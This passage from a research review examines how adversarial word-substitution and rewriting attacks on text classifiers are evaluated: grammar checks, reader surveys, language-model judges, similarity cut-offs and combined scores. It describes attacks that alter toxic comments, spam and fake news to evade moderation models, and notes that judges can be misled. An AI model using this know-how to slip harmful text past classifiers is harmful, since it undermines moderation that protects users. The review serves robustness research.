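| The wrong verb form after "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does" |

Together, these patterns rose from 67 cases to 1,054, about one for every three altered texts. A simple error count gives "they does" the same weight as a missing comma, although a reader would probably find "they does" much stranger in an otherwise well-written review.

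Morris and colleagues also built a stricter TextFooler that rejects any change for which LanguageTool reports a new error. Its rate of added errors is 0% on every dataset. This result was guaranteed because LanguageTool was both the filter and the test. Independent evidence of grammaticality would have to come from another checker or from readers.

### When people replace the words

Some added grammatical errors may be unavoidable when an attack can only swap single words. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking people to make the swaps. The study used the 43 online workers and 170 film reviews described above in the discussion of replacement words. After three practice tasks, the workers tried to fool RoBERTa while preserving each review's meaning and grammar. They had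 to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review and saw how each round affected the model's answer.

The team compared the results with four programs, using LanguageTool without its capitalisation rules. Other people rated naturalness from 1 to 5. The last column shows how far the average rating fell, counting only reviews whose sentiment readers still recognised.

| Who replaced the words | Fooled the model | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Errors per review | Reviews with added errors | Fall in naturalness |
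|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 10.8 | – | – |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11.2 | 34.7% | 0.27 |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 11.1 | 37.1% | 0.32 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 11.7 | 56.5% | 0.68 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 15.0 | 92.4% | 0.89 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 11.0 | 22.4% | 0.17 |

The first row shows why the number of errors present is a poor measure. The unaltered reviews already averaged 10.8 errors, so finding 11 in an altered review is little evidence of damage. Data preparation probably caused some of the original errors, since the reviews had lost their apostrophes and capitals, as in "movies i ve ever seen".

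People didn't produce clearly better texts than the programs. They added errors to about a third of the reviews, more often than SememePSO did, and their successful versions lost the original sentiment far more often than any program's. But they were more efficient. For successful texts that kept their sentiment, they needed 10.9 queries to the model on average, while the programs needed between 293 and about 141,000. Word swaps that fool a model without harming the text are evidently hard to find, even for people who know the language.

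BAE stands out with more than four added errors per review, even though GeneticAttack changed a larger share of the words both when it succeeded and when it failed. One likely cause is that BAE takes its replacements from BERT's vocabulary, which contains pieces of words as well as whole words. In one review, BAE changed "the dullest movies" to "the liest movies".

### Asking readers about grammar

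Some early studies had people rate how grammatical the altered texts were, but didn't clearly ask whether the attack had introduced errors. Morris and colleagues recommend showing raters the original and altered texts together and asking that question. They still prefer software to human raters, on the grounds that grammar follows rules.

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 readers and came to the opposite conclusion. Participants who saw altered texts beside their originals said 40.6% contained added errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of altered texts. They therefore argue that software can't replace readers.

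The readers reported added errors, while the LanguageTool figure counts texts with any errors, but correcting this mismatch would only widen the gap. A text with more errors than its original must contain at least one, so LanguageTool found added errors in at most 17.7% of the texts, and the readers reported them more than twice as often.

The readers may sometimes have been wrong. The questionnaire didn't define a grammar error, and some people may have counted a badly chosen word as one. Readers with better English also saw added errors more often. Those with limited proficiency saw them in 31.7% of the texts, those with professional proficiency in 40.1%, and native speakers in 45.0%.

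Readers and software can also rank attacks differently. In the survey, people saw added errors in 50.5% of TextFooler's texts and 34.5% of those from the faster GeneticAttack. Both figures are close to LanguageTool's results in the study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues. For BAE, readers saw added errors in 29.0% of texts, while LanguageTool found them in 92.4%. The two studies used different texts, and the LanguageTool figures include attacks that failed to fool the model. Readers might also take "liest" for a typing error rather than a grammatical one.

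### Do grammar errors make readers suspicious?

According to the survey, grammar errors don't make a text look computer-altered. Participants who saw a text on its own judged its grammar before saying whether they suspected a computer had altered it. The table shows how often they suspected this after each answer about grammar.

| Answer about grammar | Suspected |
|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% |
| No | 73.0% |
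| Not sure | 63.6% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues take "yes" to mean that the text contained errors, and so report that texts with errors raised much less suspicion than texts without them. But the question printed in the paper is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", where "yes" means that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis used the participants' answers unchanged, the published result is backwards, and readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical.

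The same mix-up could affect the results for individual attacks. For each attack, the paper gives one percentage from readers who saw only the altered text and another from readers who also saw the original.

| Attack | "Errors exist", text alone | "Errors added", text beside the original |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 23.7% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | 39.1% | 50.5% |
| PWWS | 34.5% | 48.0% |
| IGA | 36.4% | 47.0% |
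| Kuleshov's attack | 37.6% | 43.9% |
| SememePSO | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| FGA | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| BAE | 44.2% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 53.8% | 16.4% |
| **All altered texts** | **38.9%** | **40.6%** |

The two columns rank the attacks in nearly opposite orders, although an attack that adds many errors should produce texts that contain many errors. Their rank correlation is −0.80, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The paper warns against comparing the columns, because readers judged different texts in the two parts of the survey. That is a good reason not to compare 38.9% with 40.6%, but it doesn't explain why BERT-Attack comes last in one column and first in the other.

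If the first column actually counts "yes" answers, meaning texts that readers found grammatical, its order makes sense, because CLARE's texts, which had the fewest added errors, would rank as the most grammatical, and BERT-Attack's, which had the most, would rank as the least.

According to the paper, readers reported fewer errors in texts with more altered words, while LanguageTool found more. This third oddity also fits the hypothesis that the readers' figures count grammatical texts rather than errors, since both measures would then show grammar getting worse as more words are altered. The hypothesis would also explain why clarity ratings were higher for attacks with a higher figure in the first column (a rank correlation of 0.78).

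Readers may also take mistakes as a sign of a human author, or the suspicion table may be mislabelled. Either could explain the link with suspicion but not the other oddities. None of these explanations makes clear why the number of altered words had no measurable effect on how often readers reported added errors.

The overall percentages don't settle the question. If 38.9% of the answers were "yes", a share *n* of "no" answers has to satisfy

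$$0.446 \times 0.389 + 0.730\,n + 0.636\,(0.611 - n) = 0.603$$

for the total to match the 60.3% of altered texts that readers suspected. This gives about 44% "no" and 17% "not sure". If 38.9% were instead the share of "no" answers, the total would fit with about 37% "yes" and 25% "not sure", which is just as plausible.

The raw data could settle what "yes" means. Dyrmishi (2023) published the participants' answers and the altered texts in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*. The simplest check would be to compare the answers for unaltered and altered reviews. If "yes" means that a text respects grammar rules, it should be much more common for the unaltered ones.

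Later accounts of the survey repeat the claim without correcting it. Dyrmishi's 2024 doctoral thesis has the same tables and interpretation, and a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, also plays down the effect of grammar errors on suspicion. The conference slides by Dyrmishi and colleagues mistakenly give the share of texts with added errors as 45.28%, which is the paper's figure for the share of altered words that readers found.

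If the coding is reversed, the survey gives good reason to care about grammar, but correct grammar wouldn't be enough to avoid suspicion. Readers would still have suspected 44.6% of the altered texts they found grammatical, about twice the rate for unaltered texts. The survey also wouldn't prove that errors cause suspicion, because a strange word could make a reader doubt both the grammar and the author.

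Other studies suggest that errors do matter. In the film-review experiment by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, the five sources of altered text ranked in the same order for how often they added errors and how much naturalness their texts lost. But five sources are very few, and the match disappears when only the texts that fooled the model are counted. The phishing study described earlier found that typos made people more likely to recognise fake webpages.

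Tonni and colleagues asked readers to rate texts from 1 (certainly written by a human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Unaltered film-review sentences averaged 2.05, TextFooler's versions 2.24, and texts with deliberate misspellings 2.55. BAE's texts averaged 2.68, the highest of all. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, readers suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's.

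Tonni and colleagues also tried to predict these ratings automatically. They added LanguageTool's results to four models that already used the text and an attack detector's output, and none of the models improved. This is only weak evidence that grammar does not affect the ratings, because the models could already detect some errors from the text, and LanguageTool misses many errors that readers report.

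## Using language models as judges

Encoders, perplexity and grammar checkers all miss problems that readers notice, so researchers in many recent studies ask a language model the questions they would otherwise ask people. The judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a prompt, and the evaluator uses its answer to accept or reject the altered text.

| What the judge sees | Question | Accept the text if |
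|---|---|---|
| Altered text | Is this review positive or negative? | The label matches the original's |
| Original and altered text | Does each text imply the other? | The answer is yes in both directions |
| Original and altered text | How similar are the meanings, from 1 to 10? | The grade reaches a cut-off |
| Altered text | How natural does this sound, from 1 to 5? | The grade reaches a cut-off |

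*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* uses the second question, which is the stricter test. A pair fails if only one text implies the other, as when the altered text drops a detail.

Unlike an encoder, a judge reads both texts together, and its prompt can specify which changes matter. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compares a sentence about a project that was "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with one about a complete failure that fell short of them. The pair had a BERTScore of 0.96 and a USE cosine of 0.82, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave it 1 out of 10, the lowest grade. One pair doesn't show how often a judge is right, and a judge's answers can change with the prompt and the model version.

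### GPT-4o's verdicts on altered reviews

*LBA*, the July 2026 paper on a word-substitution attack, had GPT-4o label texts from five attacks on BERT and answer whether it fully understood each one. The ranges in the table run from the worst attack to the best.

| Texts | Originals labelled correctly | Altered texts labelled correctly | Altered texts "fully understood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 60.6–66.2% | 28.4–38.0% |
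| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 61.0–91.9% | 32.2–68.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 92.0–94.7% | 15.6–32.4% |
| News items | 89.4% | 73.2–87.4% | 9.7–15.5% |

The last column is hard to interpret because the paper gives no figures for the original texts. GPT-4o identified the right topic for 87.4% of the news items altered by LBA but rated only 15.5% of them as fully understandable, so it may have applied a very strict standard.

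GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of short film reviews correctly before the attacks and at most 66.2% afterwards. The attacks may have changed what the reviews say, in which case GPT-4o was right to change its answer. GPT-4o may instead have misread reviews whose meaning was unchanged, since it is also a language model and the attacks choose words that language models misread. In one restaurant review, LBA changed two words, turning "top notch" service into "top buttocks", and Llama 2 switched its label from positive to negative. The review still praised the food, prices and decor, so most people would presumably call it positive.

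Human labels for the same texts can separate the two explanations:

| | Judge gives the original label | Judge gives a different label |
|---|---|---|
| **People give the original label** | Label preserved | Misled judge |
| **People give a different label** | Judge missed a change | Label changed |

The ten volunteers in the LBA study correctly labelled 62.8% to 70.4% of the altered short reviews, close to GPT-4o's results. This suggests that much of the fall in accuracy reflects real damage to the reviews. Similar averages don't prove this, however, because if GPT-4o and the volunteers were each right about 66% of the texts, they could still disagree about as many as 68% of them. Only a text-by-text comparison can show how often they agreed. GPT-4o also judged short reviews from a different run, in which attacks were limited to 50 queries each, while the volunteers judged reviews from attacks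 with 100 queries, which changed fewer words.

Some evidence suggests that attacks can make judges unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels on whether answers from attacked models are harmful. When half the answers were harmful, the judges often did little better than chance. They were judging harm rather than meaning, so the result may not carry over to altered reviews, but it is a good reason to check whether judges are reliable there too.

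### Checking judges with human labels

The most detailed check is in Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026). Klein needed edits that change one property of a text and leave another alone, such as reversing a restaurant review's opinion of the food but not of the service. Two judges, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, filtered the edits. Klein showed them each original and its edited version in random order, without saying which was which or what should have changed. An edit passed only if both judges found the intended change, no other major change and no loss of fluency.

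For the restaurant reviews, five crowd workers had already labelled the opinions of food and service in every version. Klein ran the judges on 529 pairs, including 89 edits that had failed according to the workers. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Both judges accept | At least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 440 good edits | 220 | 220 |
| 89 failed edits | 14 | 75 |

The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were right. But they also rejected half of the good edits. Some of these rejections may have been justified, since the judges also checked for fluency and other changes of meaning, which the workers' labels don't cover.

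The 94% is the filter's precision, the share of accepted texts that are good. Its recall, the share of good texts that it accepts, is 50%. Like the accuracy of readers' suspicions, precision also depends on the share of good texts among those tested. If *g* is that share, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of failed texts that the judges wrongly accept, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,g}{r\,g + f\,(1 - g)}$$

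Klein's set had *g* = 0.83, *r* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.16. Many attacks produce a far smaller share of good texts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a competition entry that attacked credibility classifiers, found by manual scoring that only 11% of the altered texts had kept their meaning. If Klein's judges made errors at the same rates on those texts, their precision would be only 28%, so most of the texts they accepted would be bad.

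Low recall can also cause problems. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) filtered toxic comments that attacks had altered to get past moderation software. Some were no longer toxic, such as one in which "incompetent idiots" had become "capable geeks". The last filter kept a comment only if a prompted Mistral model and a specially trained classifier both labelled it toxic. The prompted model was only 76% accurate on its own.

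People labelled 200 comments sampled before this filter and 200 sampled after it. The toxic share rose from 88.0% to 94.2%, but the filter discarded a third of the comments. By these figures, it removed about 104,000 comments that were still toxic along with about 33,000 that weren't. The samples are small, so both numbers are rough, but most of the discarded comments were probably still toxic.

### Planting errors

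Human labels were available only for the restaurant reviews, so Klein also took edits that both judges had accepted, added one deliberate error to each and ran the judges again. The table shows how often the judges still accepted edited Amazon reviews in which the original edit had added or removed a negation. The Qwen judge in this test was a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Planted error | Qwen accepts | gpt-oss-120b accepts | Both accept |
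|---|---|---|---|
| None, same pair judged again | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The judges caught most reversals, which many encoders miss. Only the Qwen judge was very useful for detecting changes in the strength of an opinion. The acceptance rule deliberately tolerates changes to minor facts, which may be fine for a product review but not for a fact-checking claim. In the first row, which measures noise, 14% of the pairs that had passed once failed when judged again with only the order of presentation changed.

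The judges often disagreed, with a kappa between 0.06 and 0.55 depending on the type of text and edit. Klein also had them rate harmless edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. The Qwen judges accepted 44% to 72% of these, while gpt-oss-120b accepted 88% to 97%. A study of synonym attacks could therefore reach very different conclusions with a Qwen judge than with gpt-oss-120b.

Klein used two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, to check 100 edits to Amazon reviews that both judges had accepted. They rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, meaning that the opinion, its strength or a fact had changed, or that the text was broken. The 94% precision on restaurant reviews may therefore not hold for other kinds of edit, though nobody has checked these two models' ratings against human labels.

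### Comparing grades on program code

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, used GPT-4 to grade how natural altered program code looked. The attacks rename variables and functions (one changed "swapBlank" to "swapBlace"), which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged but can mislead models that analyse code. GPT-4 gave grades from 1 (clearly unnatural) to 5, and six experienced programmers graded the same test data.

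| Attack | Same grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 49% | 90% |
| Beam-Attack | 57% | 97% |
| WIR | 82% | 100% |
| MHM | 86% | 100% |

These figures are weaker evidence that the judge agrees closely with people than the paper takes them to be. GPT-4 gave between 75% and 97% of MHM's texts the lowest grade, depending on the task and the target model, so someone who gave every text a 1 without reading it would match GPT-4 about as often as the programmers did. ALERT's texts received more varied grades, but always answering 2 would still come within one grade of GPT-4 about nine times in ten, so agreement within one grade is almost meaningless here.

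Correlation is more informative than exact agreement because a judge that always gives the same grade can't produce one. Mu and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4's grades, and its grades had a correlation of 0.74 with the programmers'. CodeBERTScore, a version of BERTScore for code, had a correlation of 0.44. Edit distance had one of −0.45, which is expected to be negative because more edits should mean less natural code. The trained judge therefore did better than the older measures, although exact agreement overstates how good it is.

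The prompt may also have lowered GPT-4's grades, because it identified the second piece of code as adversarial. Klein's judges had no such hint. The small model gave a 1 or a 2 to between 4% and 9% of the unaltered code it graded, and an evaluator needs this baseline to interpret low grades for altered code.

### A similarity grade inside an attack

Sultana and colleagues use a judge during the attack. A language model rewrites a spam message or an abusive post to fool a target model. The same language model, with a different prompt, then grades how similar the rewrite is to the original, from 1 to 10. If the target isn't fooled or the grade is too low, the language model tries again, for up to eight rounds.

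The minimum grade was 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Llama's grades don't form an even scale. It gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or a 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, so any minimum from 3 to 6 would have the same effect.

The attack reached a success rate of 96.8% on hateful and offensive tweets with GPT-4o, and the successful rewrites had an average similarity grade of 8.6. In a published example, the original tweet rates a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and insults her. The attack's instructions specify a version that is "respectful and non-objectifying", and the rewrite replaces the insult with "this person". If the new tweet is no longer offensive, the target model's new label is correct. A high similarity grade can't rule this out, because the judge didn't grade whether the offence remained.

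A fake-news example has the same problem. The original claimed that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The rewrite said he "supported" it, which could be true even though the original was false.

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten abuse often seemed milder. When they checked by hand, they also found that Llama gave high grades to rewrites containing only fragments of the original, and that some fake-news rewrites with invented scenarios got high grades. But they report no systematic human ratings. The success rates therefore measure how often a rewrite passed two models' tests, not how often it kept the harmful message.

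### Three judges and no human labels

In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attack models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as allowing or blocking an action. The attack leaves the original input intact and adds a misleading note, such as a claim that earlier records are incomplete. To check that the right answer stayed the same, they used three language models as judges on 400 attacked inputs. GPT-5 found the original label still valid in 97.0% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96.5% and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in 96.75%.

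The judges' three similar averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper doesn't report whether the judges rejected the same inputs, and models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash was also the default model for writing the misleading notes, although its verdicts were no more favourable than the other judges'.

A bigger gap is that nobody tested how often these judges notice a changed label. A judge that approved everything would have reported 100%. With the same symbols as before, the share of texts that a judge accepts is *a* = *rg* + *f*(1 − *g*), so the true share of preserved labels is

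$$g = \frac{a - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose the judges accept every preserved label, so *r* = 1. If they also wrongly accept half of the changed labels, an acceptance rate of 96.75% means that 93.5% of labels were really preserved. If they wrongly accept nine in ten, only 67.5% were. A high preservation rate is plausible because the attack deletes nothing, but the three judges alone can't establish it.

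### How to check a judge

The first step is to have several people label a sample of texts without seeing the judge's answers. The sample needs both accepted and rejected texts, because accepted texts alone can't show how many good ones the judge discarded. It should also include unaltered texts as a baseline, as in surveys of readers.

A judge can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In the study of two-way implication, the judge's kappa with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64 on 150 examples, which is about as high as one could hope for, given that the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the left-out annotator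 does. The model passes if this holds for at least half of the annotators.

The evaluator should next plant errors in texts that people have accepted. Reversed opinions are essential, along with any other errors that matter for the task, such as changed numbers or "should" in place of "must". Each altered text should contain only one planted error, to show which kinds the judge misses. Fifty texts per kind is a reasonable start, but even a judge that rejects all fifty could still wrongly accept about 6% of all texts with that kind of error.

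A second judge should come from a different model family, and neither judge should be the model under attack or the one that wrote the altered texts. Requiring both judges to accept a text usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the evaluator should report precision and recall separately, along with the share of good texts in the human-labelled sample. A filter with 94% precision and 50% recall can be useful for building a clean dataset. But if most of an attack's texts are good, counting only those that pass would make the attack look about half as successful as it is.

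## Setting thresholds and reporting success

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how strict its filters are. With its usual settings, TextFooler fooled BERT on 86.6% of film-review sentences. After Morris and colleagues made the filters stricter, it succeeded on 10.6%. To calibrate the new cut-offs, they collected readers' ratings at several values and chose those at which readers agreed that the meaning survived.

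### How readers' ratings led to 0.9 and 0.98

The team first set a threshold for single words. Online workers rated whether replacing one word in a pair with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. The team grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and used the average ratings to set the minimum similarity at 0.9.

With that minimum in place, they ran the attack with five cut-offs for whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99. For each cut-off, ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts on the five-point scale from the team's earlier survey. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

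The 0.98 threshold applies only to the encoder in this survey, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, and not to USE, which TextFooler normally uses. It is also based on an average, so some texts that pass may still have lost the original meaning.

### What the stricter filters did to the attack

The adjusted TextFooler searches the same way as the original but uses the two new cut-offs and the LanguageTool filter described earlier. The table compares the two attacks on BERT. Workers rated only the three review collections.

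| Texts | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, adjusted | Success, original | Success, adjusted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

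The Yelp reviews still fell slightly short of the target of 4. Workers also found it harder to tell real film-review sentences from computer-altered ones, and their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on film-review sentences. The original attack succeeded on nine of them and the adjusted attack on one, where it changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits". The original attack had changed the same phrase to "some clever smithereens".

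To find out which filter mattered most, the team removed one at a time from the adjusted attack:

| Filter removed | Yelp | IMDB | Film-review sentences | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Grammar | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

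The word filter had by far the largest effect. With it removed and the strict sentence filter still in place, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of full film reviews but only 52.9% of single sentences. One bad word has less effect on the similarity score of a long text, which may explain part of this gap. Long texts also contain more words to replace.

The grammar filter seems to add almost nothing when combined with the other two filters, perhaps because words that pass a minimum cosine of 0.9 rarely cause an error that LanguageTool can detect. The experiment doesn't show how effective the grammar filter would be on its own.

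### Comparing searches under the same filters

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for GeneticAttack. TextFooler replaces the most influential words one after another, while GeneticAttack repeatedly combines and varies promising versions of a text. The two attacks also used different filters, so readers couldn't tell from the published figures which search was better. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the same film-review sentences with the same filters.

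| Filters | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Original TextFooler | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Adjusted | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Adjusted | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's under both sets of filters, so TextFooler's higher published success came from looser filters. TextFooler does need far fewer queries. The 91.1% in the first row differs from the 86.6% given earlier for what should be the same attack on the same collection, and the paper doesn't explain why.

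Switching the search method changed the success rate by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while switching the filters changed it by about 80 points. A new attack's lead of a few points over an older one is therefore meaningful only if both were tested with exactly the same filters. With 1,000 sentences, the 1.4-point difference under the strict filters could easily be due to chance.

Using "the same filters" also means applying them in the same way. Hauser and colleagues changed TextFooler's sentence filter to compare each version of the text with the original instead of the previous version, and then tried other cut-offs. The sentence scores in this table come from USE.

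| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Success on news items | Success on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

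In its published form, the sentence filter lowered the attack's success rate by less than four points. Comparing the altered text with the original lowered it by another 60 points on news items and 41 on Yelp reviews, with the same cut-offs. A paper that reports only the cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.878, therefore omits the more important detail of which text the filter uses for comparison.

### Better texts as training data

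Researchers also train models on adversarial texts to try to make the models more robust. Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 film-review sentences in BERT's training set. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts and the adjusted one only 825. Adding the 7,382 texts to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while adding the 825 slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust when the team repeated the attacks.

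The two sets differ in size as well as quality, so the small difference in accuracy can't be attributed to quality alone. Jin and colleagues had found that training on adversarial examples increases robustness. Robustness varied a lot between otherwise identical training runs, so Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin and colleagues trained a single model on each set and happened to see an improvement.

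Michel and colleagues had more success with translation. They trained a French-to-English model entirely on sentences with swapped letters. Attacks that swapped letters then lowered the quality of its translations by 15.7% instead of 23.6%, and its score on ordinary sentences barely changed. Training on arbitrary word replacements lowered the score on ordinary sentences and gave no protection against swapped letters. This second model had not been trained on swapped letters, so its vulnerability to them is weak evidence that preserving meaning matters. Its lower score on ordinary sentences is better evidence, because a model taught that "building do this?" and "Why do this?" have the same translation would be expected to translate worse.

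### Good texts that strict cut-offs discard

Hauser and colleagues agree that the usual cut-offs are too lenient, but object that 0.9 and 0.98 discard changes their own workers had accepted. One of the ten printed attempts may be an example. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, but the adjusted attack found no version of that sentence that met its constraints.

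The objection is more convincing for words than for sentences. Both teams measured word similarity with counter-fitted vectors, but for sentences Hauser and colleagues compared USE scores with a cut-off of 0.98 that came from a different encoder. The survey by Morris and colleagues tested no sentence cut-off below 0.95, so it doesn't show how many acceptable texts score lower than that.

Running an attack with loose filters and having people pick out the good texts afterwards can also underestimate the attack, because most attacks stop at the first version that fools the model. If that version is bad, the attack never looks for a better one that a stricter filter would have forced it to find. The safest course is to run the attack at several cut-offs and have people rate a sample from each.

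### Estimating how many attacks are valid

Rating single changes is quicker than rating whole texts, but most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimated the quality of whole texts from ratings of single changes. They call an attack valid if every change in it preserves the meaning, which is a different test from asking whether readers still give the right label. If *q* is the share of acceptable changes and *p*(*i*) is the share of successful texts with *i* changes, their estimate is

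$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, workers rated 24% of the changes above the cut-off of 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree"). If the changes in a text are independent, 24% of texts with one change are valid, 5.8% with two (0.24²), 1.4% with three (0.24³) and less than one in a million with ten.

Suppose 10% of an attack's texts have one change, 10% have two, 10% have three and the rest have ten. The formula gives 2.4% + 0.58% + 0.14%, or about 3.1%, most of it from the texts with a single change. Using the actual numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues got around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

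The independence assumption is doubtful. Some sentences are easier to reword than others, so a text with one acceptable change is probably more likely to have a second. For two changes whose acceptability has a correlation of ρ, the share of valid texts is *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). The table extends this to more changes using a standard model in which the share of acceptable changes varies from text to text according to a beta distribution.

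| Correlation between changes | Two changes | Three changes | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.4% | Under 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.9% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Nobody has measured the correlation. A moderate correlation would make the share of valid texts several times larger among texts with three changes, but the overall share could never exceed 24% unless the texts with few changes also had better changes.

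Hauser and colleagues believe their estimate is, if anything, too high. They suspect that readers are less willing to accept several changes together, even if each is fine on its own. They also point out that most of these attacks choose their last change to keep the sentence as similar as possible to the original. The earlier changes must then be worse than average, so a text with many changes is less likely to be valid.

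But in a text with only one change, that change is also the last. Such texts should therefore be valid more often than 24% of the time, and they contribute most of the total. For this reason, the estimate may be too low. The sample is also small, and 24 acceptable changes out of 100 are compatible with a true share between about 17% and 33%.

The exact figure of 96% invalid attacks is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that most of the attacks change the meaning is still well supported. Asking people to judge whole texts would avoid the problem.

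### Adding similarity and damage

A cut-off treats a text just above it as a full success and one just below it as a failure. Michel and colleagues avoid this for translation with the sum described in the first section, in which any total above 1 counts as a success. Two of their French examples, both with swapped or repeated letters, show how this works:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
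| Original | Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès. | C'était en Juillet 1969. |
| Altered words | "Ilss", "dierctement", "engagaent" | "C'étiat", "Jiullet" |
| Translation before | They direct it directly by engaging more cases. | This was in July 1969. |
| Translation after | de plus. | This is. in 1969. |
| Input similarity (chrF) | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Loss of quality | 0.84 | 0.00 |
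| Sum | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The first result is reasonable, but the second makes the attack look weaker than it was, in both input similarity and damage to the translation. A French reader would recognise "Jiullet" as easily as "dierctement", and the input similarity is lower mainly because two typos disturb a larger part of a short sentence. The translation also lost the month, but the score shows no damage because the broken output happened to match the human reference, "This is from July, 1969", at least as well as the correct translation did.

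A sum also lets an attack make up for a ruined input by doing more damage to the output. Against one of the French translation models, the sum averaged 1.10 for swapping letters, almost exactly 1.00 for replacing words with arbitrary ones, and 0.93 for replacing them with nearby words. Ranking by the sum would thus favour arbitrary words over nearby ones, although arbitrary words preserved less of the input. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using the sum only where a single number is necessary.

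### Multiplying the scores

Przybyła and colleagues had a similar reason for creating the BODEGA score, which they designed for attacks on misinformation detectors. They saw no good way to fix a minimum similarity, since nobody knows how many words one can swap in a news report before it stops being credible. The score is a product of three parts:

$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{BLEURT} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}\right)$$

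Each attempt's score is the product of confusion, BLEURT and character similarity. Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 if it doesn't, so any failed attempt scores 0. BLEURT, the learned measure of similarity in meaning, runs from 0 to 1 here. A text that fools the classifier with a BLEURT of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.95 scores 0.76. The attack's result is the average score over all attempts.

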